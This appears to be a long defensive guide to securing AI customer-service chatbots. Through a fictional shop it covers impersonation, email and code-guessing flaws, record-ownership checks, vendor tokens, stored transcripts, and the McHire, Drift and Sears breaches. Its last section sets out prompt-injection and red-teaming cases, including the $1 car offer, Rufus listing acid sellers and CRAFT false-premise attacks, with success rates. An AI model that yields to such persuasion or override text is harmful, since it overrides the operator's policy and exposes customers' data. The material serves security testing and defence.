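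AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow systems, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. The catalogue entry is more restrained, stating that an impersonator could do whatever the impersonated user was allowed to do. An attacker using an administrator's email address would have the administrator's permissions, so in that case the two descriptions largely agree.

Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported no known use of the flaw by attackers. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user, so attacks could have gone unnoticed. He suggests comparing the network address in the transaction logs with the user's usual one.

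### Flaws in email, codes and phone lines

Chatbots that work by email or phone have similar faults. In *Hacking AI customer service agents*, published by the bug bounty company Intigriti, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) describe research that earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends, without automated scanning tools. They don't name the companies or say how many chatbots were tested, so the research shows that these flaws exist in live systems but not how common they are.

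Some AI support agents identified customers by the "From" line of an email, which the sender can forge. Mail systems can check whether a message really came from the domain it names, but some agents ignored the results. Others applied the check to one address in the message and looked up the account under another. The agent could then send the customer's data to an address the attacker had added.

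The software must use the address that passed the check for the lookup, and should reject a message that names more than one sender. Replies should go only to the address on file. Even a genuine email is weaker evidence of who is asking than a login, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that a customer's automatic out-of-office reply can include a stranger's words in a properly signed message to the company. A customer can therefore start a request by email but should log in to approve it.

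In another case, the attacker legitimately proved control of an email address but still received someone else's data. Email addresses may contain extra text that mail servers ignore. The chatbot's software and the server it queried each followed their own rules but read the address differently. The software copied the whole address, including the extra text, into a web request for the customer's profile, and the server looked up part of the extra text as the address.

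To prevent this, the software should convert an address to one standard form when it arrives and refuse any that contains unusual characters. Once the customer has proved control of the address, the software should look up the account number and use only that from then on.

Some attackers could get around limits on the number of guesses. One agent required a code emailed to the customer before it would change a phone number, and it allowed only a few guesses. It counted guesses separately for each spelling of the email address, so an attacker could get three more by entering a variant that reached the same mailbox. On automated phone lines, a caller could hang up and start again. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number. Some phone lines checked only that the caller's number matched, and anyone can fake a caller number.

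The limit matters because a four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values. An attacker allowed five guesses has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, while one with unlimited guesses at the same code is certain to succeed. If the system issues a new four-digit code for every attempt, 10,000 guesses still have about a 63% chance of success, although Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that the method fails in this case. New codes do alert the owner, who receives an email for each one.

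A limit on wrong guesses per account doesn't stop someone who makes five guesses on each of 10,000 accounts. That person should expect to get into five accounts if the codes have four digits. With six-digit codes the expected number is 0.05, so longer codes help, as does a cap on wrong guesses across the whole system.

**Transcripts from the company's own address.** Many chatbots will email a copy of the conversation. The visitor wrote much of that text, and in some cases could have it sent to somebody else. The recipient gets a stranger's message from the company's real support address, which gives mail services no reason to flag it. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that most security teams regard this problem on its own as minor. Besides restricting its transcript tool to the address on the customer's account, Pellow's should have the tool send a link to a page behind the login instead of the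 text.

### Tying each request to a login

In all these cases, software accepted a claim about identity, such as a username, email address or sender line, when it needed proof. This mistake is easy to make with a chatbot because customers naturally introduce themselves in the conversation and the model can read what they write.

When Ruth logs in at Pellow's, the website gives her browser a long random string and records which account it belongs to. Her browser returns the string with every request, so the site can recognize her from one page to the next. The chatbot should identify her only by this login session. If Ruth types her name or customer number into the chat, the bot can use it to address her politely but not to choose an account.

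The vendor's server runs the chat, so it must reliably identify the logged-in customer. It can't trust an account number sent by the browser, because Tom could change it. Pellow's website can instead issue a short note containing the account number and an expiry time a few minutes away, signed with a secret key that only Pellow's and the vendor hold. The browser sends the note to the vendor's server, which rejects it if Tom has altered the number. Each of the vendor's clients needs a different key, or a leak at one shop would expose all of them, as ServiceNow's shared secret did. Pellow's own account software should check the note again when a tool call arrives, so that a mistake by the vendor doesn't open every account.

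The server should then fill in the account number itself, just as a refund tool's code can supply the order number. A tool for changing the contact email needs only the new address from the model. This is safer than letting the model supply the account number and checking it against the session, because a programmer can forget the check on one of several code paths, as Meta's letter shows. The server must still check that an order belongs to the customer, because a customer may have several orders and must choose one.

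A visitor who hasn't logged in has no account number, so the server should leave the account tools out of the list it sends to the model. The bot can still answer questions about lamps and delivery times.

A login isn't enough for every request. Someone who has stolen a shop customer's password, or sat down at her unlocked laptop, has a valid session and could change the email address, have a new password sent there and lock her out for good. Any change to the details that can recover an account (the email address, phone number, password or second factor) therefore needs approval through a contact that was on file before the request. The customer has to give that approval outside the chat, on a page that the shop's software controls.

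The website, chatbot, email agent and phone line should all read and update a single counter of wrong guesses at codes, stored with the account number. A shared counter lets a stranger use up Ruth's guesses on purpose. Pellow's can limit this nuisance by blocking only recovery by code, for an hour or so, and leaving the ordinary password login open.

### An email change at Pellow's

Suppose Tom wants to get into Ruth's account, which holds her address and order history. The table shows how a careless design and a sound one each handle three attempts, from weakest to strongest.

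| Tom's attempt | Careless design | Sound design |
|---|---|---|
| He opens the chat without logging in, says that he is Ruth and asks for a new contact email | The model passes on Ruth's username and the new address. The tool sends a code to the new address, Tom reads it back, and the tool makes the change | The server finds no login, so the model has no tool for the change. The bot gives him a link to the login page |
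| He logs in as himself and asks for the change on Ruth's account | The tool changes whichever account the model names | The tool can change only the account in Tom's session, which is his own |
| He has stolen Ruth's password and logs in as her | The tool sees a valid login and makes the change | The server emails a link to Ruth's old address, and nothing changes until someone approves it there |

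In the first row, every component of the careless design works as its programmer intended. The model interprets the request correctly, the email arrives, and the code matches. In the shop's logs, this would look like a customer changing an email address and passing verification.

The sound design takes Ruth about a minute when she makes the change herself. She logs in and gives the bot her new email address. The server sends a code to the new address, to catch typing errors, and an approval link to the old one. The approval email has fixed wording that names the new address and explains that approving will move the account to it. It includes no text from the chat, so nobody can use it to send her their own message. Once she approves, the server makes the change and sends a notice to the old address with a link that can reverse the change for the next few days. During those days, the bot offers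 no refunds on the account, and no one can change its other recovery details.

The design fails if Tom can also read Ruth's old mailbox. A second factor that doesn't depend on email, such as an authenticator app or a passkey (a login key stored on a device), would still stop him. The design also fails if Ruth has lost access to that mailbox, because she can't approve anything.

### Customers who cannot log in

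When customers have lost both their password and access to their old contact details, an operator can leave account recovery out of the chat, let the chatbot verify them, or send them to human staff.

Leaving account recovery out of the chatbot is the safest option for everyone who isn't locked out. The bot links to the ordinary reset page, which sends messages only to the address on file, so the chatbot adds no new way into the account. This is close to Willison's advice after the Instagram takeovers. It harms people who can't access the old address, including victims whose details a hacker has already changed. At a lamp shop the loss is small, since a customer can open a new account and ask staff about any order still on its way. On Instagram, a customer may lose years of photographs or the main channel of a business.

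That loss is the argument for verifying people in the chat. Meta told Isaac and Tan that the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts rose by 30% in 2025, and credited its automated support agents. Meta gave no underlying numbers, and other changes may have contributed, but the gain is plausible because victims told 404 Media that they had no way of reaching a person.

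Security then depends on what the chatbot accepts as proof of identity. An outsider can fake a location or a selfie and find out personal facts. It is much harder to fake something the owner registered before the trouble began, such as a passkey, a printed backup code or a phone that is still logged in. Ordinary code should check the proof and give the model only the result, so that nothing said in the chat can change that result.

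Human staff can ask questions that an attacker didn't expect and notice when an answer sounds rehearsed, but they are slow and expensive, and they can be deceived or bribed. Before Meta's AI tool, recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks, according to a blog that Krebs on Security quotes. The Next Web notes that the trade in stolen usernames long relied on bribing insiders at phone companies to move a victim's number to another phone. If a support worker can press a button to immediately change any customer's email address, the system has the same flaw as Meta's tool. The server should apply the same rules to staff as to the bot.

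A waiting period makes any of these routes safer. The operator writes to every contact already on file, waits, for example, three days, and cancels the change if anyone objects. The Instagram takeovers took only minutes, so even a short delay would have given many owners time to react. A delay does little to protect accounts that nobody watches. The Obama White House account, which hackers defaced that weekend, had been dormant since 2017, although Meta disputes that they got in through the support tool.

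Pellow's would probably do best to keep recovery out of the chat and have staff handle the few remaining cases, with the waiting period. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can't do that for everyone, so it has more reason to automate recovery for owners who registered a strong proof in advance and keep its staff for those who didn't. Neither has a good reason to let a chatbot move an account to a new address because the person in the chat can read mail sent there.

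## Securing the accounts, interfaces and stored conversations behind the chat window

People who apply for a job at McDonald's often chat first with Olivia, a bot that collects their contact details, asks which shifts they can work and gives them a personality test. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia. It failed because the bot seemed to answer only from a fixed list. Within a few hours, however, they could read any applicant's record through a staff login page and an interface (a set of requests that one program accepts from another), neither of which applicants see.

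Several of the largest known exposures of chatbot data did not require tricking a model. An operator can look for the faults behind them by working inwards from the login page, checking who has privileged accounts, whether the server verifies who owns each record, what separates one company's data from another's, which tokens connect the chatbot to other software, and how long conversations are stored.

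### Listing every administrator and test account

Olivia runs on the site McHire, which 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. The site steers restaurant managers to McDonald's own login system, but Carroll and Curry noticed a smaller link for staff of Paradox.ai, the vendor that built Olivia. They entered 123456 as both username and password, and the site let them in as the administrator of a test restaurant. All the restaurant's employees worked for Paradox.

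Nobody had logged in to that account since 2019, according to Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025). The company had raised its password standards since creating the account but never changed the old password, and it conceded that it should have closed the account.

Collections of stolen passwords that circulate among criminals contain signs of a wider security problem at Paradox, although the company called the lapse an isolated incident (Krebs on Security, 2025). At the end of June 2025, malware on the personal device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam copied hundreds of passwords, most of them weak or reused. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox accounts of several large clients, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Similar malware had infected another Paradox employee's computer at the end of 2024.

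Paradox replied that few of the passwords still worked and that it had required single sign-on with a second factor since 2020. But the stolen data included the developer's password for that sign-on system and a session cookie due to expire in December 2025. A thief who copies such a cookie can sometimes skip both the password and the second factor. A server can reject a cookie before it expires, however, and nobody has shown that this one would have worked. Krebs on Security reported no use of the stolen logins against clients.

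In February 2019 Paradox announced that it had passed audits against two well-known security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. It later told Krebs on Security that its contractors did not have to meet its internal security standards at the time. A buyer who asked only for the certificates would not have learned this.

For Pellow's, this step means asking the vendor for a list of every account that can see more than one customer's data, exported from the login system rather than compiled from memory. The list should cover Pellow's own staff, the vendor's staff and contractors, test shops, and accounts used only by programs. Each account needs a named person responsible for it, and those used by people also need a second factor and a recent login. The vendor should close any account that doesn't meet these requirements.

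An account that nobody can explain is a failure, as is a password older than the current rules, a login option that bypasses the second factor, or a vendor's refusal to list its own staff's accounts. Pellow's should ask for a new list whenever the vendor changes hands, because old accounts can easily remain after the people who knew about them have left. Paradox now belongs to the personnel software company Workday, which announced the acquisition in October 2025 (Workday, 2025).

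### Checking on the server who owns each record

The guessable password alone would have exposed only a test restaurant with invented jobs. Carroll and Curry applied for one of those jobs and saw that the manager's page fetched their application using a record number, about 64,185,742. They lowered the number by one and received the details of a real applicant to another McDonald's. The server never checked whether the record belonged to the test restaurant, a flaw called insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

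The reply included the applicant's name, address, email, phone number and answers to every form. It also included a token that let anyone who had it log in to the applicant's side of the site as that person. The page needed the contact details, but it is hard to see why a manager's browser would ever need that token.

The figure of 64 million people that news reports often gave for the exposure matches the record number, so it is a count of records. Someone who applied to three restaurants may have three records, and Paradox wrote that most records belonged to no identifiable candidate and held no personal data. The number of people affected is therefore lower, perhaps much lower, and nobody has published it. The researchers opened seven records, five of which contained personal details.

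Paradox was confident, based on its logs, that no other outsider had used the test account. But Carroll and Curry wrote that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have retrieved applicants' data the same way, which would include ordinary restaurant managers. The test account's logs wouldn't show what those managers did. To rule out earlier abuse, Paradox would have had to search for any account that fetched applicants from restaurants the account didn't manage, and the company hasn't said whether it did.

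The researchers reported the flaws at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June, after emailing people more or less at random because Paradox published no security contact. The password stopped working within an hour and 45 minutes. When the researchers asked the following evening, Paradox wrote that it had finished the full repair within a few hours of the report. McDonald's also said that Paradox fixed the problem the same day, according to Communications of the ACM.

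Matching the account on a record to the one in the login session is enough to control customers' access to their orders, but not staff access to job applications. A manager may read an application only if the applicant applied to a shop that manager runs, so the server has to check that the shop on the application is among those on the manager's account. This check is safest inside the database query. If the query looks for application 731 only among applications to the manager's shops, a mismatch returns nothing, and a programmer can't fetch the record first and then forget to check it.

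*Broken object level authorization*, a guide titled with this flaw's formal name, recommends checking every request for access to the database, including any that browsers send to it directly.

Chattr's hiring bot served fast food chains in the United States. The company used Firebase, a Google platform that lets code in a visitor's browser read and write a database directly, so the database's own rules are the only check. In January 2024 a student who writes under the name MrBruh found that Chattr's rules checked authentication but not authorisation, so they refused strangers but gave every registered user full rights. Chattr's website had no sign-up page, but Firebase let him register anyway. He recounts in *How I pwned half of America's fast food chains, simultaneously* that he could then read the names, phone numbers, messages and some unencrypted passwords of applicants, managers and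 Chattr's own employees.

MrBruh could also write to the database. 404 Media's *Hackers Break into AI Hiring Chatbot* reports that the group could seemingly accept or reject individual applicants. Chattr fixed the rules the day after MrBruh reported them. The same mistake is common well beyond chatbots. MrBruh and his friends then scanned other sites for it, and Willison's *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* (2024) reports that they found about 124 million unprotected records in 900 applications. Only 24% of the owners they contacted repaired the fault.

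### Testing with two accounts

A tester can look for missing ownership checks with two customer accounts, A and B. The tester should own both, so that a failure exposes nobody else's data. At Pellow's, the tester logs in as B, orders a lamp, chats with the support bot and notes the number of each record this creates. The tester then logs in as A and sends the server A's usual requests, but with B's record numbers.

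| Request | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for A's own order | The order arrives | A refusal, which means the test is faulty and later refusals prove nothing |
| A asks the server for B's order | The same "not found" reply as for an order that doesn't exist | Any of B's details, or a different error that confirms the order exists |
| A asks the support bot for B's order | The tool returns nothing to the model | The tool returns the order, even if the bot then declines to discuss it |
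| A asks for a refund on B's order, or a new delivery address | "Not found", and B's order is unchanged | The change goes through, even if A couldn't read the order |
| A opens the link to B's chat transcript | A refusal | The transcript opens |
| Someone with no login sends all of these requests | A refusal or the login page | Any data |

When a tester asks the support bot for another customer's order, the tool's log needs checking as well as the chat window. The model may refuse to discuss the order after the tool has already sent it that customer's address. A tester who reads only the reply would record a pass, even though a differently worded request might later reveal the address.

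Changing a record needs its own test because programmers often write the code for reading and changing records separately, and may put the access check in only one of them. The tester should also log in as B afterwards to see whether anything has changed, since a server can return an error after making the change.

The hiring bot needs the same test with two managers from different shops. That test would have caught the fault in McHire, which Paradox's penetration tests missed. Paradox did not explain why, but a tester with a single login can easily miss this kind of flaw because they have no second set of records to request.

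Once written, the test takes almost no effort to repeat. If Pellow's has 12 functions that accept a record number, trying each one with no login, as another customer and as a manager from another shop takes 36 requests, which a program can send in seconds. *OWASP API Security Top 10*, a set of personal notes by alivedise, recommends running such tests automatically and blocking any new version of the software that fails. That seems right for a chatbot, because its tools change often.

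### Record numbers that nobody can guess

Carroll and Curry found other applicants' records by subtracting from a record number, which wouldn't have worked if McHire had numbered its records at random. A version 4 UUID, a common kind of random identifier, has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. If 64 million records had such identifiers, an attacker making a billion guesses a second for a year would have less than a one in a trillion chance of finding one. Random identifiers also hide how many records exist, which McHire's numbering revealed.

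But an attacker may not need to guess record numbers, which also appear in browser histories, emailed links, exported spreadsheets, log files and the replies to other requests. So OWASP's *API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026), a testing guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, includes long random identifiers and even tokens among the values that attackers swap.

Suppose a warehouse manager leaves Pellow's after saving the link to a colleague's job application. If the random number in the link is the only protection, the manager can still open the application years later. With an ownership check, the link stops working when Pellow's closes the manager's account. Pellow's should use both, because the check controls who may see a record, and the random number limits the damage when a programmer leaves the check out of a new function.

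### Keeping one company's data apart from another's

A vendor usually runs many companies' chatbots on the same servers. Paradox wrote that the flaw in McHire affected only McDonald's, because other clients had separate copies of the system. Such separation can limit a serious breach to one client, but sharing credentials across clients can undo it. A Paradox developer used one password for several clients' accounts, and ServiceNow shipped the same connection secret to every customer.

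Google's Dialogflow CX had a weakness in the separation between one company's chatbots. Companies use the service to build bots for customer support, financial services and health care, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Developers can add their own Python code to a bot, such as a check on the format of an order number. Google runs that code on its own servers, and it used a single shared environment for all the bots in a Google Cloud project, the unit in which a company groups its software and permissions.

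*Rogue Agent* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a flaw that let the code attached to one bot overwrite the file that ran the code of every other bot in the project. Someone with permission to edit a single bot could therefore read conversations with the others and send messages that appeared to come from them, such as a request to re-enter a password. The attacker could then restore the original bot, and everything would look normal in the company's console. Google's logs did not record the overwriting. The shared environment also had open internet access, so it could send data out and bypass the network limits a company had set for its own project.

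The attack required an insider or a stolen developer account, according to The Hacker News (2026), so a stranger in the chat window couldn't have started it. Varonis and Google know of no case in which it was used, but the logs missed the crucial step, so this is fairly weak reassurance. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished repairing it in June 2026. Google also patched a separate flaw in March, in which the function for importing a bot's instructions lacked an authorisation check. This could have let a user with certain roles take over a whole project, according to *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

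If Pellow's had built its bots on Dialogflow CX and put both in one project, a contractor hired to improve the lamp bot could have read job applicants' conversations, even though Pellow's had given the contractor no rights over the hiring bot. Separate projects would have kept the bots apart but required some extra administration. A vendor that puts several clients' bots into one project takes the same risk with all of them.

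The question to ask the vendor in an audit is which systems and credentials Pellow's shares with the vendor's other clients. These may include databases, secret keys, the document store used for retrieval, the servers that run custom code, and support staff logins. Sharing a database is normal and can be safe as long as every query names the client, but sharing a secret key is neither normal nor safe.

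Pellow's can test some of this from outside. The vendor sets up a second, invented shop and adds a product that exists nowhere else, such as a heron-shaped lamp called the Marlowe. The tester then asks the Pellow's bot about the Marlowe. If the bot describes it, the retrieval store mixes clients' documents. If it doesn't, the model may still have received the passage and ignored it, so the vendor should also show which passages the search returned. For custom code, the tester gives one account the right to edit a single bot and checks whether that account can read or change anything in another bot.

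### Limiting tokens and making them expire

A support bot that creates tickets or books calls has to log in to other software. It usually uses an access token, a long string that the software accepts in place of a username and password. Many services issue these tokens under a standard called OAuth. Anyone who holds the token can generally use it without a second authentication factor.

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a chat product for company websites, to copy customer data from hundreds of businesses without needing to talk to a chatbot. Mandiant, the investigation company hired by Drift's owner Salesloft, traced the theft to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store source code. According to the summary of the findings in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to that account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from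 it. They then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens Drift used to connect to its customers' other software.

Most of the damage came through Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 8 and 18 August the attackers exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The theft did not result from a flaw in Salesforce itself. In The Record's *Salesloft*, Larsen, an analyst at Google, put the number of victims at 700 or more. One was Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment service, where the attackers accessed customers' identity documents and Social Insurance numbers.

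Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually precise timeline of its breach. It had connected Drift to Salesforce so that website visitors could contact it. On 12 August the attackers logged in with Drift's token. Over the next few days they counted accounts, contacts and users and studied how the support team handled cases. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the copying. Cloudflare learned of the breach six days later.

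The export took three minutes, too little time for a person to act on an alert, so the limits have to work automatically. A chatbot that passes on enquiries probably needs to create new cases but not read every old one. If its token had allowed only that, the attackers could have filed false enquiries but copied very little. Where a bot does have to read records, an hourly cap on how many it can read would help.

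Salesloft published the network addresses that Drift's servers connected from and told customers to treat connections from anywhere else as suspect. Salesforce accounts that accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would have refused connections from the attackers' computers. The attackers had been inside Drift's cloud servers and might have worked from there instead, but that would have been harder to do and easier to notice.

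Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. The attackers had access to Cloudflare's data for about four and a half days before the export. A weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling within that period, and it would have locked them out unless they could also steal the new token. Short-lived tokens give less protection when the software also stores a refresh token, which it uses to obtain new ones. A thief who takes both can keep renewing access, so the operator also has to be able to cancel the refresh token.

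Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Krebs on Security reported that the public notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two products but did not mention that tokens had been stolen. Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August Google found that the attackers had used tokens for Drift's email feature to open a few companies' mailboxes. When a vendor reports a problem with one connection, an operator should cancel all of that vendor's tokens before investigating.

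To cancel a chatbot vendor's access quickly, Pellow's needs a list of every token the vendor holds. Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other products with keys they managed themselves, and only those customers could cancel them. For each token, the list should give what it opens, what it may do there, the addresses it may be used from, its expiry date and who can cancel it. A token fails the audit if it has administrator rights, has no expiry date or works from the tester's own laptop. The audit also records a failure if staff need more than an hour in a rehearsal to cancel everything the vendor holds.

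The list also matters when a company stops using a chatbot, because removing the chat window from a website doesn't cancel the tokens behind it. Kayako, a Drift competitor, reports that Drift's owners announced its gradual retirement in March 2026.

### Deciding how long to keep conversations

After its support cases were stolen, Cloudflare searched them and found 104 access tokens for customers' Cloudflare accounts. Customers had pasted them in, unasked, while explaining their problems. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and saw no suspicious use. People tell a support bot whatever seems helpful, so stored conversations gradually accumulate passwords, addresses and account numbers.

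One such archive, which anyone with a web browser could open, belonged to Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair business whose bot, Samantha, books appointments by chat and phone. *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (Fowler, 2026) describes three databases with no password or encryption, which held about 3.7 million files from 2024 to 2026. Some 2.1 million were text files from chats, 1.4 million were recorded calls and their transcripts, and the rest were spreadsheets and further audio. File counts are only a rough guide to the number of conversations, since one file held 54,359 complete chats. Fowler looked at a limited sample, which included names, home addresses, phone numbers and repair details.

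Some recordings lasted up to four hours because customers had not hung up, and the bot kept recording whatever they said at home. Sears had no use for these conversations, which were unrelated to repairs. A phone bot should end the call after a minute or so of silence, or when the caller stops answering it.

The transcripts contained links to the recordings they came from, which led Fowler from one database to the others. Long random file names would not have protected the recordings, because the links included them. He reported the exposure to Sears's parent company, Transformco, which closed the databases the next day. He never found out whether Sears or a contractor ran them, how long they had been open, or whether anyone else had seen them.

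In a later article, *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler recommends collecting less data and deleting it after a fixed period. If Pellow's has 1,000 chats a day and keeps them all, a leak after two years would expose 730,000 chats. Deleting them after 90 days would reduce that to 90,000, or about 12% as many.

How long the shop should keep a record depends on what it uses the record for. Pellow's takes returns for 30 days, and a customer may dispute a card payment some months after that, so it is reasonable to keep support transcripts for six months. It could delete audio after 30 days, once staff have had time to correct the transcript. A recording adds little to a dispute, and a customer can't change a leaked voice as they would a password. The shop has to keep hiring conversations for as long as a rejected applicant can bring a legal claim, which varies by country.

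Short retention can leave investigators without the old records they need. The attackers were in Salesloft's systems for about five months before anyone noticed. Pellow's can reduce this problem by storing the security log separately from the conversations. The log needs the time, the account, the network address and the number of each record that someone opened, but none of the words in the chat. Pellow's can safely keep the log for two years and delete the transcripts after six months.

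Software can also remove secrets before it stores a conversation. After the theft, Cloudflare wrote tools that searched the stolen text for strings that looked like its own tokens. Running the same search before storage would have kept many of the 104 tokens out of the archive. The search will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, so deleting stored conversations is still necessary.

Encryption would have protected the Sears files from someone who happened to find them, and Fowler writes that he moves on when he finds encrypted data. It would not have protected the McHire records, because the server would fetch and decrypt any record for anyone who requested it.

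To check this step, the auditor sorts the archive by date and confirms that the oldest item is no older than the rule allows. The auditor then looks for copies in backups, exported spreadsheets, and the vendor's and model provider's systems, because a deletion rule that covers only the main database would miss them. Finally, the auditor opens the link to a recording in a browser that isn't logged in. If the recording plays, Pellow's has the fault that Fowler found at Sears, and will have trouble fixing it if nobody can name the person who runs the storage.

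## Keeping customers from talking the chatbot out of its rules

A customer can log in properly, ask only about their own order, and still want something the shop forbids, such as a discount, a late refund, the bot's confidential instructions or free use of the language model behind it. Checks on identity and ownership don't prevent this. If the customer gets it by persuading the bot to break its rules, that is direct prompt injection.

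### Joke offers and free answers

In December 2023, Chris White, a California musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. He asked it to write a computer program, and it did, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). After his screenshots spread, other people began testing the bot too. On 17 December, Chris Bakke announced in a post reproduced by Gizmodo Australia that he had bought a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. Fast Company reports that he had first told the bot to agree with whatever he said, and that the car was worth $76,000. The bot replied that the offer was legally binding, but it was not, according to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*.

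Fullpath, which supplied such bots to several hundred dealers, shut this one down. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that people had tried for hours and that most attempts failed. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused. But a bot that anyone can try for free has to refuse nearly every time. The bot could only write text, so nobody got a car. If it had had a tool that created orders at a price taken from the model, the dealer would have had real sales to cancel.

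A chatbot that only produces text can still cost a company money. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a partial refund that the airline didn't offer, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the bot was a separate legal entity. That customer had relied on the answer in good faith, which would be much harder to claim for someone who tricked a bot into a $1 offer.

In spring 2026, viral posts that all used the same image as proof claimed that McDonald's support bot would debug programs for free. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no sign of this and that the company believed the screenshots were fake. A similar story about Chipotle's bot, Pepper, had spread in March. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokesperson, told the trade publication CIO that someone had Photoshopped the post, and that Pepper doesn't use generative AI and can't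 write code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* nevertheless reported that a developer had turned Pepper into a coding assistant. Both companies had a motive to deny the stories, but screenshots are easy to forge, and Evans made a specific claim about how Pepper works that would be embarrassing to get wrong.

The misuse of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is much better documented. In *Bad Rufus*, Dror and Lanyado (2024) of Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found that it would answer almost any question. Rufus refused to say where to buy acid, but when they asked for acid and a T-shirt, it declined to help with the T-shirt and listed shops that sold acid. When they asked for robbery equipment, it refused, but the page displayed suitable products underneath. The restriction seems to have covered the model's text but not the product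 search.

Fast Company describes the acid exchange as recent, though it dates from July 2024. By March 2026 Rufus was less predictable. In Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, a reporter got it to compare two types of processor on the first try, though that is arguably a fair question for a shop that sells computers. Rufus stopped partway through an answer about the AI industry, and other attempts failed. Amazon merged Rufus into Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Retires Rufus and Launches Alexa for Shopping* (2026).

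Free use of the chatbot for unrelated tasks is the easiest of these problems to contain. Kaya and colleagues built a sales assistant, and a strict system prompt stopped ordinary users from getting it to write a program. An operator can also limit its bill, without having to judge any question, by capping the number of messages and the length of replies for each visitor. Few customers need 30 answers a day, so a cap at that level would rarely affect them.

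### Why persuasion needs no technical trick

When a refund rule exists only in the system prompt, the model has to decide whether the rule applies, and much of the information about the case comes from the customer. A customer can then get a refund by telling a plausible lie. The lie contains no command to ignore instructions and no odd formatting, so a filter that looks for attacks will treat it as an ordinary complaint.

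Experiments on whether customers can talk a chatbot out of its rules mostly build on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks from 2024. One language model plays the customer and another plays the agent, which has a written policy and tools for changing an invented airline's or shop's database. Software then compares the database with the correct final state. A successor, tau²-bench, adds a telecoms company. The simulated customers tend to be unrealistically cooperative, a weakness that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". A good score therefore shows how well an agent serves honest customers.

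In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) turned tau-bench into a security test. They assembled 20 airline and 30 retail requests that an agent should not carry out as asked, and ran each four times. In their attack method, CRAFT, several models read the company's policy, invented a false premise that would satisfy it, and listed facts the customer should withhold. For example, a traveller with a non-refundable ticket might claim to have bought insurance and not mention a change of plans.

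The table shows the airline results with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both the customer and the agent.

| What the simulated customer did | Success per try | Cases with a success in four tries |
|---|---|---|
| Told a false story planned around the policy | 70% | 85% |
| Made emotional appeals | 50% | 65% |
| Told the agent to override its instructions | 47.5% | 70% |
| Kept insisting | 47.5% | 65% |
| Simply asked | 42.5% | 60% |
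| Used a well-known jailbreak text | 35% | 50% |

The jailbreak text worked less well than simply asking. Removing the component that planned the false story lowered the success rate from 70% to 47%, so most of the gain came from a lie that fitted the rule.

In the retail tests, the agent had to verify the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive. Planned attacks got past GPT-4o in only 2.5% of tries but got past Qwen2.5-70B, the weakest agent, in 32%. This rule is probably easier to follow because it requires the same step whatever the customer says.

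False claims of authority and claims of urgency can also get AI agents to break rules. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), false claims of authority, such as having the chief executive's permission, cut rule-following by nearly 49% on average, and agents skipped two-factor authentication or exported sensitive data unencrypted. The models in that test were also of GPT-4o's generation. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents under pressure from employees. Claims of urgency pushed every model's compliance towards zero when its instructions didn't tell it to resist pressure. When the instructions did, gpt-oss-120b followed the rule in at least 96% of runs under eight other tactics, but in only 63% or 45% under urgency, depending on the size of the fine at stake.

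Nakash and colleagues also tried strengthening the instructions. Marking the policy as more important than the customer's messages helped little. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply helped most, but CRAFT still succeeded at least once in four tries in more than 80% of cases.

### Results on newer models

Newer models do better on the same airline cases. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran CRAFT attacks against GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and 20% of tries succeeded. That is a large fall from 70%, although the model playing the customer may have differed. Adding a second model that checked each proposed change to the database reduced the rate to 12.5%. PolicyGuide, in which the second model follows the whole procedure from the start of the conversation, reduced it to 8.7%. Each system faced 80 tries, so 10 attacks succeeded against the first checker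 and 7 against PolicyGuide, a difference that could easily be chance.

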